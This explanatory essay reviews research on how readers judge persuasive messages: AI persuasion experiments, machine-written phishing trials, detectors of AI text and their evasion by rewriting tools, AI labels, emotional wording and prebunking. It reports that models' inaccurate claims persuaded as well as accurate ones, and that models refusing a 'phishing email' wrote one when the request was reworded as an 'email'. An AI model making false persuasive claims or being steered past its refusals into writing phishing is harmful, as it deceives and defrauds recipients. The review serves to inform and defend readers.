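The simplest explanation is that each claim is a small piece of evidence, and people move further towards a position as they hear more evidence for it. This fits with people's reports that they learned more from the unrestricted models. It also fits with false claims persuading about as well as true ones, since listeners who can't tell them apart will give them equal weight. The gains do seem to shrink as claims pile up. An increase from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim, compared with 0.30 in the earlier study, though the two studies used different models. Shrinking gains would make sense if persuaders use their best evidence first.

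Another possibility is that most claims do nothing for a given listener, and a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to them. If each claim has a probability p of being that one, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has a 5% chance of succeeding with a given listener, 12 claims would succeed with 46% of listeners and 37 claims with 85%. This explanation also predicts shrinking gains. But if it were the main one, a model given information about its listener should have had a large advantage, because it could choose the right argument immediately. In the 2025 experiments, that information added less than half a point. This objection isn't decisive, because models may be poor at guessing which argument will work, and people tend to reveal what worries them in a dialogue anyway.

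The last explanation is that people treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one. Psychologists have generally found that opinions formed with little thought fade sooner, so if this explanation were right, the models' effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effects. They didn't, but both effects were so small by the follow-up that the comparison is unreliable.

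The first explanation seems the most likely, mainly because each of the others makes a prediction that didn't come true, though all three could be partly right. A better test would add trivial or repetitive claims to an otherwise fixed argument. If persuasion still rose, people would be responding to the number of claims.

The resident can at least guard against the last one by checking where the figures come from. If eight figures about falling bills all come from the same four towns, they are not eight separate reasons to vote yes.

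### People did not notice the false claims

After each conversation, people rated their partner on several questions, including whether the partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the two measures shared a quarter of one per cent of their variation.

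Accuracy varied widely from model to model, so people had plenty of false claims to notice. Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would weaken the correlation, but they are unlikely to have reduced a strong one to 0.05. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also tied as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

In these conversations, the feeling of being lied to was a cue with almost no validity. If the resident finishes the water message without feeling deceived, she has learned almost nothing about whether its figures are right. But the participants were in the middle of a conversation, so the result may not apply to people who stop to look things up. The question also did not cover paltering, in which the partner misleads without making anything up.

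### After ten months

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. From the experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people gave their views a second time, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

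Whether the effect counts as durable depends on the decision. An effect of 2 points after ten months is remarkable for a single chat of about 14 minutes, but it would rarely change anyone's mind about a vote. The resident's vote is a week away, and neither study measured opinions after a week. The effect then is probably between the immediate figure and the one-month figure, or about 3 to 6 points for a static message.

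The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People who had chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. When people received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

### Why the average study finds no machine advantage

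Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, reached a much less dramatic result. They pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons, that had tested models directly against human persuaders. Their measure was Hedges' g, which puts results from different scales into a common unit:

g ≈ (average for machine persuasion − average for human persuasion) ÷ standard deviation

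The pooled difference between machine and human persuasion was 0.02 standard deviations in favor of machines, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 opinion scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be a machine advantage of half a point. Machine persuasion was therefore about as effective as human persuasion, but this doesn't mean that it has no effect.

The difference from the debater experiments has several likely causes. Seven of the 12 comparisons used static messages, where a human writer has time to think and a model's speed gives it no advantage. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, nearly five months before the debater experiments began. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also gave their models the most effective prompt from earlier research, while the meta-analysis averaged results across the various prompts earlier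 researchers chose.

The meta-analysis can't show which of these factors matters most. Individually, neither the model nor the format made a significant difference. When Hölbling and colleagues put all the factors into one analysis, models did much better relative to humans in dialogue than with static messages. But that analysis estimated five separate effects from 12 results, and it also found that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this analysis may be fitting noise.

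The meta-analysis is probably the better guide to how machines compare with people at writing a persuasive letter, since the debater experiments had no static messages. The water message is probably not much more persuasive than it would be if a person had written it. A campaign might still prefer a model because it can write a different letter for every street at almost no cost.

### Paid readers, and honest persuasion

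All these figures come from people who had agreed to take part, nearly always for money. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two turns for the same pay but stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many were interested. Still, unlike the resident who gets the letter, they had set aside time to take part. If only one household in five reads the letter, an effect of 6 points among readers becomes an average of 1.2 points across the town.

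People in paid studies may also give the answer they think the researchers want. This probably explains little of the effect, because some of it lasted for months and people gave away real money.

The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A letter from an unknown group has the same disadvantage, but a message from a neighbour or a doctor might be more persuasive than any of the models.

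The results also don't measure manipulation. They measure how far people moved towards the position the researchers assigned, whether they had learned a true and relevant fact or believed an invented one. Most of the claims in the 2025 experiments were accurate, and some participants may have ended up with better-informed opinions. The resident might move 6 points towards a yes vote whether or not the letter's figures were accurate and fairly chosen.

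## Checking the spelling and guessing whether a machine wrote it

A spelling check won't help the resident with the water message, which has no mistakes. Most machine-written text has none either, so people now wonder whether a clean text was written by a machine. Most readers guess about as well as chance. Good detection software and some heavy users of chatbots do much better, but a reader who knows whether a machine wrote the text still doesn't know whether it is honest.

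### Why fraudsters made mistakes

Email made it almost free to send one message to a million people, so a fraudster could profit from a tiny response rate and had little reason to pay an editor. Many fraudsters were also writing in a second language. Banks and councils usually had someone check their letters. Spelling mistakes in a letter from "your bank" were therefore a fair reason for suspicion, though the evidence on typos in other misleading texts, such as health rumours, was mixed.

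Some fraudsters may also have gained from looking ridiculous, as Herley (2012) argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* A message costs almost nothing to send, but somebody has to answer the replies, and most people who reply never pay. Suppose a fraudster spends $20 worth of time on each reply and takes $2,000 from each victim. If a believable message brings 10,000 replies and 50 victims, he loses $100,000. If sceptics delete an absurd one, so that it brings only 500 replies and 25 victims, he makes $40,000.

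Herley's example was the far-fetched tale of West African riches. Fox News added typos as another example when it reported the research, but it's hard to know whether anyone misspelled words on purpose.

A language model removes most of these reasons for mistakes. It writes clean prose in many languages for a few cents. If it can also handle the replies, the fraudster no longer needs to put off doubters to save time.

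Some official advice now accounts for well-written machine text. Phishing emails pose as legitimate ones to get people to click a harmful link or give away information. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that AI can produce these emails without the usual spelling and grammar mistakes. The FBI made a similar point in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024).

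Training has been slower to change. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026), in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, taught 30 people nine signs of phishing, including grammatical errors. The participants then sorted emails that the researchers had written with ChatGPT and addressed to staff at an imaginary energy company. The researchers wanted the emails to be plausible, so few contained grammatical errors.

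The participants missed 25.3% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. That gives a d' of about 1.88 and a c of about +0.28. The positive c means they leaned towards accepting what they read, even straight after a lesson on phishing. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the lesson helped.

Winokur and colleagues also counted how many of six other features each email had, including links, urgent wording and an outside sender. With each additional feature, participants' odds of catching a phishing email rose by about 46%, and their odds of correctly identifying a legitimate one fell by about 32%. Participants were using these features to judge the emails, so they tended to miss phishing emails that had few of them.

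### Click rates for machine-written phishing

Phishing trials have an advantage over most persuasion experiments because researchers can send the emails to people's real inboxes and count who clicks. In an early trial with 112 people, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, found that 30–44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails, compared with 19–28% for generic phishing emails and 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method.

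A year later, the model's emails worked as well as the experts'. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, largely through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing. For half of them, an automated tool searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email to match. The human experts wrote one email about research jobs and sent it to everyone in their group. A control group got an ordinary spam email that the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it.

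The newest trial is much larger. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university, using fairly small models that an attacker could run on their own hardware. For comparison, a researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 tailored emails by hand, spending five minutes looking up each person and two minutes writing each email.

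| Email | University volunteers, 2024 | University staff, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, from a person | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, from a model | (not tested) | 3.7% |
| Tailored, from a person | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored, from a model | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored, from a model with human edits | 56% | (not tested) |

Each 2024 group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could be 20 points higher or lower than the 54% figures. The staff in the 2026 trial clicked much less, probably in part because the university trained them regularly and had warned them that a phishing exercise was coming.

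In the 2026 trial, the generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them. The comparison is imperfect because the human email was about a password and the model's invited people to a survey. But *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), a study of about 9,000 university employees, also found that machine-written phishing performed much like human-written phishing.

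Tailoring an email affected clicks more than whether a person or a machine wrote it, though the effect was smaller than the 2026 headline figures suggest. Czybik and colleagues report that tailored machine emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. But they could tailor emails only for staff with information about them online, and most of the generic emails went to staff without any. They also sent the generic machine email to about 300 randomly chosen people who had information online, and roughly 7% clicked. The click rate for tailored emails was about 50% higher than that, but this estimate is based on only about 20 clicks in the generic group.

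The volunteers in the 2024 trial explained their decisions in their own words. About 40% of those who got a machine-written email said they trusted it because it was personally relevant, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and nobody in the control group. Volunteers trusted the machine's and the experts' emails equally for their presentation, which included spelling, grammar and layout. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender.

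*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) supports the same conclusion. People rated 35 machine-written phishing emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails from a public collection. Ratings of the machine-written emails tended to be less suspicious when the personalisation was stronger (a correlation of −0.49) and the sender more credible (−0.44). When the writing is clean, people apparently judge an email by whether it fits their lives and whether they believe in the sender.

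None of these trials sent the same email with and without mistakes, so they can't show how much bad spelling would have put people off. Clicking on an email is also different from changing an opinion, because someone may click out of curiosity, while the resident has to decide whether to believe an argument.

### Why smooth writing feels true

Besides avoiding suspicion, clean writing may make claims seem truer. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement as truer when it is easier to take in, a quality called fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to call a statement true when the colour made it easy to read.

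If easy wording adds credibility as easy-to-read colours do, clear machine-written text should seem somewhat more credible whether or not it's true. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) found a pattern consistent with this in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They asked 697 people to judge tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Some were real and others were written by GPT-3, which was already an old model when the study appeared.

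| Tweets | False tweets judged false | True tweets judged true | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 92% | 72% | 1.99 | −0.41 |
| Written by GPT-3 | 89% | 84% | 2.22 | −0.12 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, using the formulas given at the start. People accepted more of GPT-3's tweets than human-written ones, whether true or false, so the bigger change was in response bias. They were no worse at telling true from false when GPT-3 was the author, and perhaps slightly better.

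Spitale and colleagues didn't measure fluency, and GPT-3's tweets may have differed in other ways, such as giving clearer explanations. Still, the results suggest that if the water message reads smoothly, the resident may become more willing to believe it before she has considered any of its claims. An honest letter that read as smoothly would have the same effect on her.

### Guessing the author

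The participants in that study also tried to identify the tweets written by GPT-3, and did no better than chance. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) investigated why people find this so hard. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read short self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Some came from real websites, and language models of the time wrote the rest.

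In the three main experiments, people correctly judged whether a human or a machine wrote the text 50–52% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy was 51.6% when they were paid for correct answers and 51.2% when they were told after each answer whether they were right.

People's guesses still agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would predict, which means people were relying on some of the same cues. Jakesch and colleagues compared the features that made people suspect a machine with the features that machine-written profiles really had.

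| Feature of the profile | What readers inferred | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A machine | A machine |
| Nonsense | A machine | A machine |
| Grammatical problems | A machine | A person |
| Long words and unusual word pairs | A machine | A person |
| "I" and similar words | A person | Neither |
| Family topics | A person | Neither |

Readers took grammatical problems in a profile as a sign that a machine had written it, but such problems were a sign that a person had. Readers also underused repetition, the best cue. Repetitive profiles had 47% higher odds of being machine-written, but the odds that readers suspected a machine were only 8% higher. A simple rule based only on repetition and nonsense would have been right 58.8% of the time.

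Hartwig and Bond's work on lying, described earlier, found that people mostly look for the right signs but that the signs are faint. People guessing whether a machine wrote a profile also trusted several wrong signs, which makes them easier to fool. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles people would think were written by a human, then used it to choose among machine-written ones. People judged the chosen profiles to be human-written 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles by real people.

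Those models are now very old, and newer ones repeat themselves less. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts, some written by people and some by six models, including GPT-4o and much smaller ones such as Mistral 7B. People rated the texts on two sliding scales, one for whether a machine or a person had written the text and one for whether it was fake or legitimate. Machine and human texts got almost the same average score on the first scale, and no model stood out as easier to spot.

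This study is weaker evidence than it looks because machines had written about 98% of the texts. That probably left fewer than 50 judgments of human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart. The study also reports that 1,054 participants each judged at least five texts. That would make more than 5,000 judgments, which doesn't fit its other published figures. Its result agrees with the larger 2023 experiments but adds little to them.

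### Readers and software that can tell

Some people are very good at recognizing machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, hired readers to label 300 English non-fiction articles as human or machine-written. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong about only one article. These readers did well even when the researchers had paraphrased the machine's text or tried to make it sound more human. They noticed words that models overuse, a formal style and a lack of originality.

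The difference from Jakesch and colleagues' results probably comes from experience. Their participants got feedback on a few short profiles, while frequent users have read a great deal of machine text. The articles were also longer than the profiles, which gave readers more evidence. But results from five skilled readers don't show how well the average chatbot user would do.

Commercial detectors give each text a score and call it machine-written if the score passes a threshold. They can make two kinds of mistake:

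false-positive rate = human texts flagged as machine-written ÷ all human texts

false-negative rate = machine texts passed as human ÷ all machine texts

Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate and usually increases the share of machine-written text that the detector misses. A teacher who might accuse a student of cheating should want a very low false-positive rate, while a website trying to keep out fake reviews may accept a higher one.

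In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The passages ranged from restaurant reviews to extracts from novels. With thresholds chosen to suit each type of text, Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages of every type and missed at most 2% of machine passages. GPTZero and OriginalityAI each wrongly flagged up to about 2% of human passages, and they missed up to 7% and 5% of machine passages respectively. An older free detector was nearly useless because it wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on their type.

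These thresholds gave each detector its best chance, because Jabarian and Imas chose them using the same passages they tested the detectors on. They then ran the machine passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to make it look human-written. The table shows the share of GPT-4.1's passages that each detector missed.

| Detector | Product reviews | Rewritten reviews | Blog posts | Rewritten blog posts |
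|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.5% | 67.8% | 0% | 44.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8% | 8.9% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Pangram | 0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

Running machine-written text through a cheap rewriting tool made GPTZero miss about half of the blog posts and two-thirds of the reviews. Pangram's accuracy hardly changed, but Jabarian and Imas expect detectors and rewriting tools to keep overtaking each other, so these August 2025 results may not hold for newer tools.

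The resident may not have a commercial detector, but she could paste the message into a chatbot and ask. Whether that works depends heavily on the chatbot. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) reports how 15 general-purpose models judged 1,000 human texts and 15,000 machine texts. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 99.2% of the time on average. An older Qwen model averaged 48.5%, because it called almost everything human.

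The newest models' writing was harder to detect, and Claude Opus 4.7's was the hardest. The human texts came from a public collection, so some of the models may have seen them in training, which would make those models look better at recognising human writing than they are. Yuan and colleagues also found that specific details could lead a model to mistake machine text for human text. The water message contains many such details, including pipe ages and repair costs.

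At 300 words, the message is long enough for a good detector if a model wrote all of it. But Jabarian and Imas tested only passages that were entirely human or entirely machine-written. A campaign volunteer might write a rough draft, have a model rewrite it and then change a few sentences back, in which case there is no simple answer to whether a machine wrote it.

### Knowing the author barely changes the effect

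A reliable AI label would tell the resident that a machine wrote the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether such a label makes people harder to persuade. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated their support again.

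Gallegos and colleagues had GPT-4o write one message on each of four subjects, then corrected any factual errors. The messages argued for paying college athletes, for holding social media companies liable for harmful posts, against importing prescription drugs and against geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate). The researchers picked subjects on which few people had firm opinions, so that the messages would have a chance to change readers' minds.

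Everyone who got the same subject read the same text. A randomly chosen third of participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, another third were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Most people believed the label they were given (94.6% for the AI label and 89.3% for the human label).

Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The study had no control group that read something unrelated, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the persuasive effects in the last section. The comparison between labels is still sound because the labels were assigned at random.

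| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |

The first row matters more for policy, because human writing would normally carry no label. At the pessimistic end of the interval, the AI label would have removed less than 2 of the nearly 10 points. The label also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

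The second row is less certain. Among people who believed the label they saw, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.82 points compared with the human label, a difference just short of statistical significance. Older people also reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

The effect may have been small partly because many people who saw no label didn't assume a human author. Only 39% thought a person had written the message, while 31% thought a machine had and the rest weren't sure. Readers were less suspicious in 2022, when 94.4% of those who read a machine message in one of Bai and colleagues' experiments thought a human had written it. The label also described the AI as an *expert* model, which may have made it sound authoritative.

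Gallegos and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people can judge a factual, logical argument without caring who made it. If so, the label might matter more for a personal story, where the author's experience is part of the argument, but they didn't test one. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, adds that the data are from 2024 and that people's trust in AI may have changed since.

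Altay and Gilardi found that readers trusted headlines less when they had an AI label, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Trust ratings and changes of opinion are different measures, so both findings can be right. A label that makes people more doubtful may lower their trust in honest machine-written text as much as in dishonest text.

### Honest writers use models too

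Even a perfect detector would show only whether a machine wrote the text, and machine authorship can become a less valid cue to manipulation. Suppose models write 80% of manipulative letters and 30% of honest ones. The cue's validity is the difference, 50 percentage points. If honest groups start using models for 75% of their letters, the validity drops to 5 points, even though the manipulators haven't changed anything.

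Honest writers have good reasons to use a model. Jabarian and Imas mention people who correct their grammar with software and people who draft in a second language and ask a model to rephrase the text. A residents' group with no budget might do the same with a fair and accurate letter about the water company. A manipulator with money can hire a copywriter instead, and the letter will pass any detector that works properly because a person wrote it.

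In the NEST-Phish experiment, ChatGPT helped write both the phishing emails and the legitimate ones, so participants could not have told them apart by detecting machine text. They still sorted 82% of the emails correctly by using other features, such as the sender and the request.

Heiding and colleagues found the same problem from the attacker's side. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but would write the same thing when asked for just an "email". The researchers concluded that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent. Spelling checks, authorship checks and AI labels can't reveal that intent. An intent warning does address it, because it is a warning that a model may have been instructed to persuade.

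A better reason for AI labels than making people harder to persuade is that some texts are useful only because of who wrote them. A product review is supposed to come from someone who bought the product, and a letter that begins "I have lived here for thirty years" is less useful if the writer hasn't. In those cases, the fact that a machine wrote the text is direct evidence about a claim in it, at least if the model invented the experience rather than tidying up someone's account of it.

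Labels could also help people judge how many others hold an opinion. One campaigner can use a model to write letters from fifty supposed residents, and the council may think that half the town wants to sell. Knowing that a machine wrote all the letters would give the council a reason to check whether the fifty people exist, though it wouldn't disprove the letters' arguments. Some readers may also want to know who or what wrote the text they are reading, as they might want to know that a speechwriter wrote a politician's speech.

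All of this depends on senders being honest about their methods. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of machine-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for. A campaign might meet that condition by having someone read and approve the water message before publishing it. A dishonest sender can also leave the label off, and if labels become common, readers may take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the text.

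## Checking for emotional tone, extreme claims and known tricks

Emotional wording was somewhat more common in misinformation written by people than in misinformation written by machines. But readers already distrust emotional wording, and removing it makes a false claim more believable. Short training videos teach people to recognise emotional language and other common tricks, but have done much less to help them tell true claims from false ones. The videos are little help to a resident who receives a calm, moderate letter that uses none of those tricks.

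A warning about emotion can be about the text or the reader. The CRAAP test's question about tone is about the text, while the Receipts Check's question about feelings is more about the reader. The evidence for these two kinds of warning is quite different.

### How good a sign emotional language was

Carrasco-Farré (2022), in *The fingerprints of misinformation*, compared reliable news with six kinds of unreliable content, including conspiracy theories, junk science and clickbait, across more than 92,000 articles. The study measured emotional language, appeals to moral values and social identity, and the complexity of the grammar and vocabulary, and found significant differences between reliable news and the unreliable kinds. *Which linguistic cues make people fall for fake news?* (2023) cites deception studies with similar findings, in which deceivers wrote simpler messages with more emotional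 words.

A difference that shows up across 92,000 articles may still be too small to help with one of them. Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, studied 33,591 posts on X to which volunteers had attached Community Notes, short comments that correct a post or add context. The volunteers also recorded whether they thought each post was misleading. For every extra percentage point of negative language, the number of "misleading" verdicts rose by about 0.04%, after allowing for the number of notes. The calmest tenth of posts scored below 2% for negative language and the most negative tenth above 87%. Moving from one of those levels to the other multiplies the expected number of verdicts by:

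1.0004⁸⁵ ≈ 1.03

That is an increase of 3 or 4%, which probably understates how useful the cue was. A post only got a note if someone doubted it, so most ordinary calm posts are missing from the data. But among posts that already looked doubtful, negative language gave readers almost no help in picking out the misleading ones. A reader who waited for anger or fear before becoming suspicious would not have questioned the calmest tenth. These posts date from January 2021 to April 2023, so people probably wrote nearly all of them.

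Emotional language does help a post to spread. In the same data, the expected number of retweets rose from 2,281 to 3,047 between those two levels of negative language, and likes rose from 12,185 to 14,057. A campaign has a reason to sound heated if it depends on strangers to pass its message on, but not if it delivers a letter to every home.

### The same false claim in calm words

Phillips and colleagues tested whether emotional words make a false claim more convincing by writing two versions of each claim, one with negative emotional language and one without. Comparing articles can't show this, because heated articles also tend to make different claims. The first two experiments had about 1,000 participants each and used only false claims. Participants who saw no fact-check rated the calm version about a third of a point more believable on a five-point scale, which the researchers had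 not expected.

A third experiment was a reanalysis of ratings from 509 people who had judged 32 headlines, half of them true, on a six-point scale. Emotional wording lowered belief in the false headlines by 0.35 points and in the true ones by 0.14. The gap in belief between true and false headlines was about 2.00 points with emotional wording and 1.79 with calm wording. A manipulator who removes the emotion therefore makes a false headline more believable and reduces readers' ability to tell it from a true one by about a tenth.

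The effect varied widely from claim to claim. The claims were single sentences, and the first two experiments used only negative emotion, so a page of warm, reassuring prose might work differently.

Fact-checks reduced belief in the calm versions more. In the first two experiments, the drop was 41% and 33% smaller for the emotional versions, mainly because people already doubted them. The resident therefore has more to gain from looking up a calm claim than an angry one, though she is more likely to want to look up the angry one.

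### Noticing your own feelings

In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 409 people how strongly they were feeling each of 20 emotions, then had them rate the accuracy of real and fake political headlines on a four-point scale. People in a more emotional state believed the fake headlines more, and it hardly mattered which emotion they felt. Those with the highest scores for negative emotion rated fake headlines 1.45 points above the bottom of the scale, compared with 0.50 for those with the lowest scores. Both groups believed the real headlines about equally.

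They reported these feelings before they saw any headlines, so the headlines can't have caused them. A reader who is anxious about something else could be easier to fool, whatever the tone of the text.

Martel and colleagues ran four more experiments with 3,884 people to test cause and effect. They told some participants to rely on emotion when judging headlines and others to rely on reason, while a control group got neither instruction. The table shows average ratings on a six-point scale, calculated from the published estimates.

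| Instruction | Fake headlines | Real headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on emotion | 2.32 | 3.53 |
| Neither | 2.20 | 3.51 |
| Rely on reason | 2.23 | 3.55 |

Relying on emotion raised belief in fake headlines by about 10%, measured from the bottom of the scale. But the instruction to rely on reason, which is the one that resembles a check, did no better than no instruction. The control group already rated their use of reason at 3.90 on a five-point scale, and people given the instruction rated theirs only slightly higher, at 4.14. If the resident reminds herself to put her feelings aside, she may be doing what she would have done anyway.

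The evidence on emotion isn't very strong either. The instructions were blunt enough for participants to guess what the researchers expected, and the fourth experiment, which recruited people through a different company, found no effect.

A feeling that the text provokes is harder to interpret. Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, found that people who felt angrier at misinformation had often recognised it as misinformation. Their participants were mostly educated and left-leaning, so this may not hold for everyone. But if a message makes the resident angry, it may be because she has already recognised that it is misleading. A courteous letter about pipes is unlikely to provoke a feeling strong enough to make her stop and check it.

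### How prebunking works

Prebunking, or inoculation, borrows its logic from vaccines. People meet a weak form of a manipulation technique first, in the hope that they will resist the full-strength version later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five videos of about a minute and a half with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each one follows the same steps:

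1. It warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate them, so that they have a reason to defend themselves.
2. It names a technique and explains what is wrong with it.
3. It gives harmless, funny examples, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy* to illustrate incoherence.

The examples are fictional and avoid politics, so that viewers don't feel the video is attacking their side. Teaching a technique also means nobody has to decide in advance which claims are false.

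The five techniques were emotionally manipulative language, incoherence (arguments that contradict each other), false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others), scapegoating and ad hominem attacks (targeting a person instead of their argument). In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, half watched one of these videos and half watched a video about freezer burn. Everyone then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral one on the same subject, and each participant saw one of the two at random.

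The table shows how much the videos improved discernment, measured as the gap between a person's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts. It again uses Cohen's d, this time to compare two groups of people.

| Technique taught | Recognising it | Judging which posts to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
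| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.49 means about 69% of people who watched the emotional language video were better at recognising the technique than the average person who hadn't. For trust, with a d of 0.25, the figure is about 60%. When Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the emotional language experiment a year later with 1,068 people, the gains were larger (d = 0.67 for recognition and 0.44 for trust).

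These are good results for ninety-second cartoons, but each experiment tested only the technique its video had just explained, so viewers knew what to look for.

### On YouTube, and a month later

Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements, at about five cents a view. Around 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them saw a single headline and a question about which technique, if any, it used. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar people who hadn't seen either video.

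Viewers were about 5% better at naming the technique. The researchers measured this gain with Cohen's h, which compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of viewers and non-viewers who answered correctly. The result was h = 0.09, slightly below the 0.10 the team had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. The effect was larger for the false dichotomies video (0.13) than for the emotional language video (0.05), and an h of 0.05 is a difference of at most about 2.5 percentage points.

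Every headline in this trial used one of the two techniques. Viewers who had only become more likely to answer "emotional language" to any headline would also have scored higher, so the scores can't separate discernment from response bias. Most viewers answered about 18 hours after watching, and there was no later follow-up.

Other research suggests that the gains fade. Text and video training stays useful for roughly 30 days, according to ScienceUpFirst's summary of a study of psychological "booster shots". Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024) report in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest* that training wears off quickly unless people take a test straight afterwards. Experiments may therefore make prebunking look more durable than it would be in practice, since volunteers nearly always take such a test and most people who see an advertisement don't.

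### Better judgement or more suspicion

Researchers tested inoculation with games before they made the videos. In the best-known game, Bad News, players act as producers of misinformation and learn six common strategies by using them. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023) reports that this kind of inoculation makes misinformation seem less reliable and less persuasive. That finding covers only how people judge misinformation, and people who had become suspicious of everything would judge it the same way.

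Modirrousta-Galian and Higham made this objection in 2023, when they used signal detection theory to reanalyse trials of the games. They found that players had become more suspicious of news in general and hardly any better at telling true news from fake. The experiment they later ran with Seabrooke, described earlier, also found no improvement. Some of the method's leading supporters, including van der Linden and Lewandowsky, replied with a meta-analysis that applied signal detection theory to a larger set of trials. It found better discernment and no general rise in suspicion.

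Part of this disagreement is about what readers are supposed to detect. In the video experiments, they had to distinguish posts that used a technique from posts that didn't. Someone could get very good at that without getting better at spotting falsehoods, because both true and false posts can be written with or without emotional language.

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested people's ability to recognise manipulation separately from their ability to judge whether headlines were true. Across five studies with 7,286 people, they used headlines based on real true and false stories, and varied whether the headlines were emotionally manipulative. A video on emotional manipulation helped people recognise it, as in the earlier research, but didn't help them tell true headlines from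 false ones.

Discernment improved when the researchers combined the video with a prompt to think about accuracy, because people then believed more of the true headlines. The video alone taught people to spot emotional manipulation, but they needed a separate reminder to judge whether the claim was true.

For the resident's purposes, these studies matter more than the argument over the games, though they don't cover paltering.

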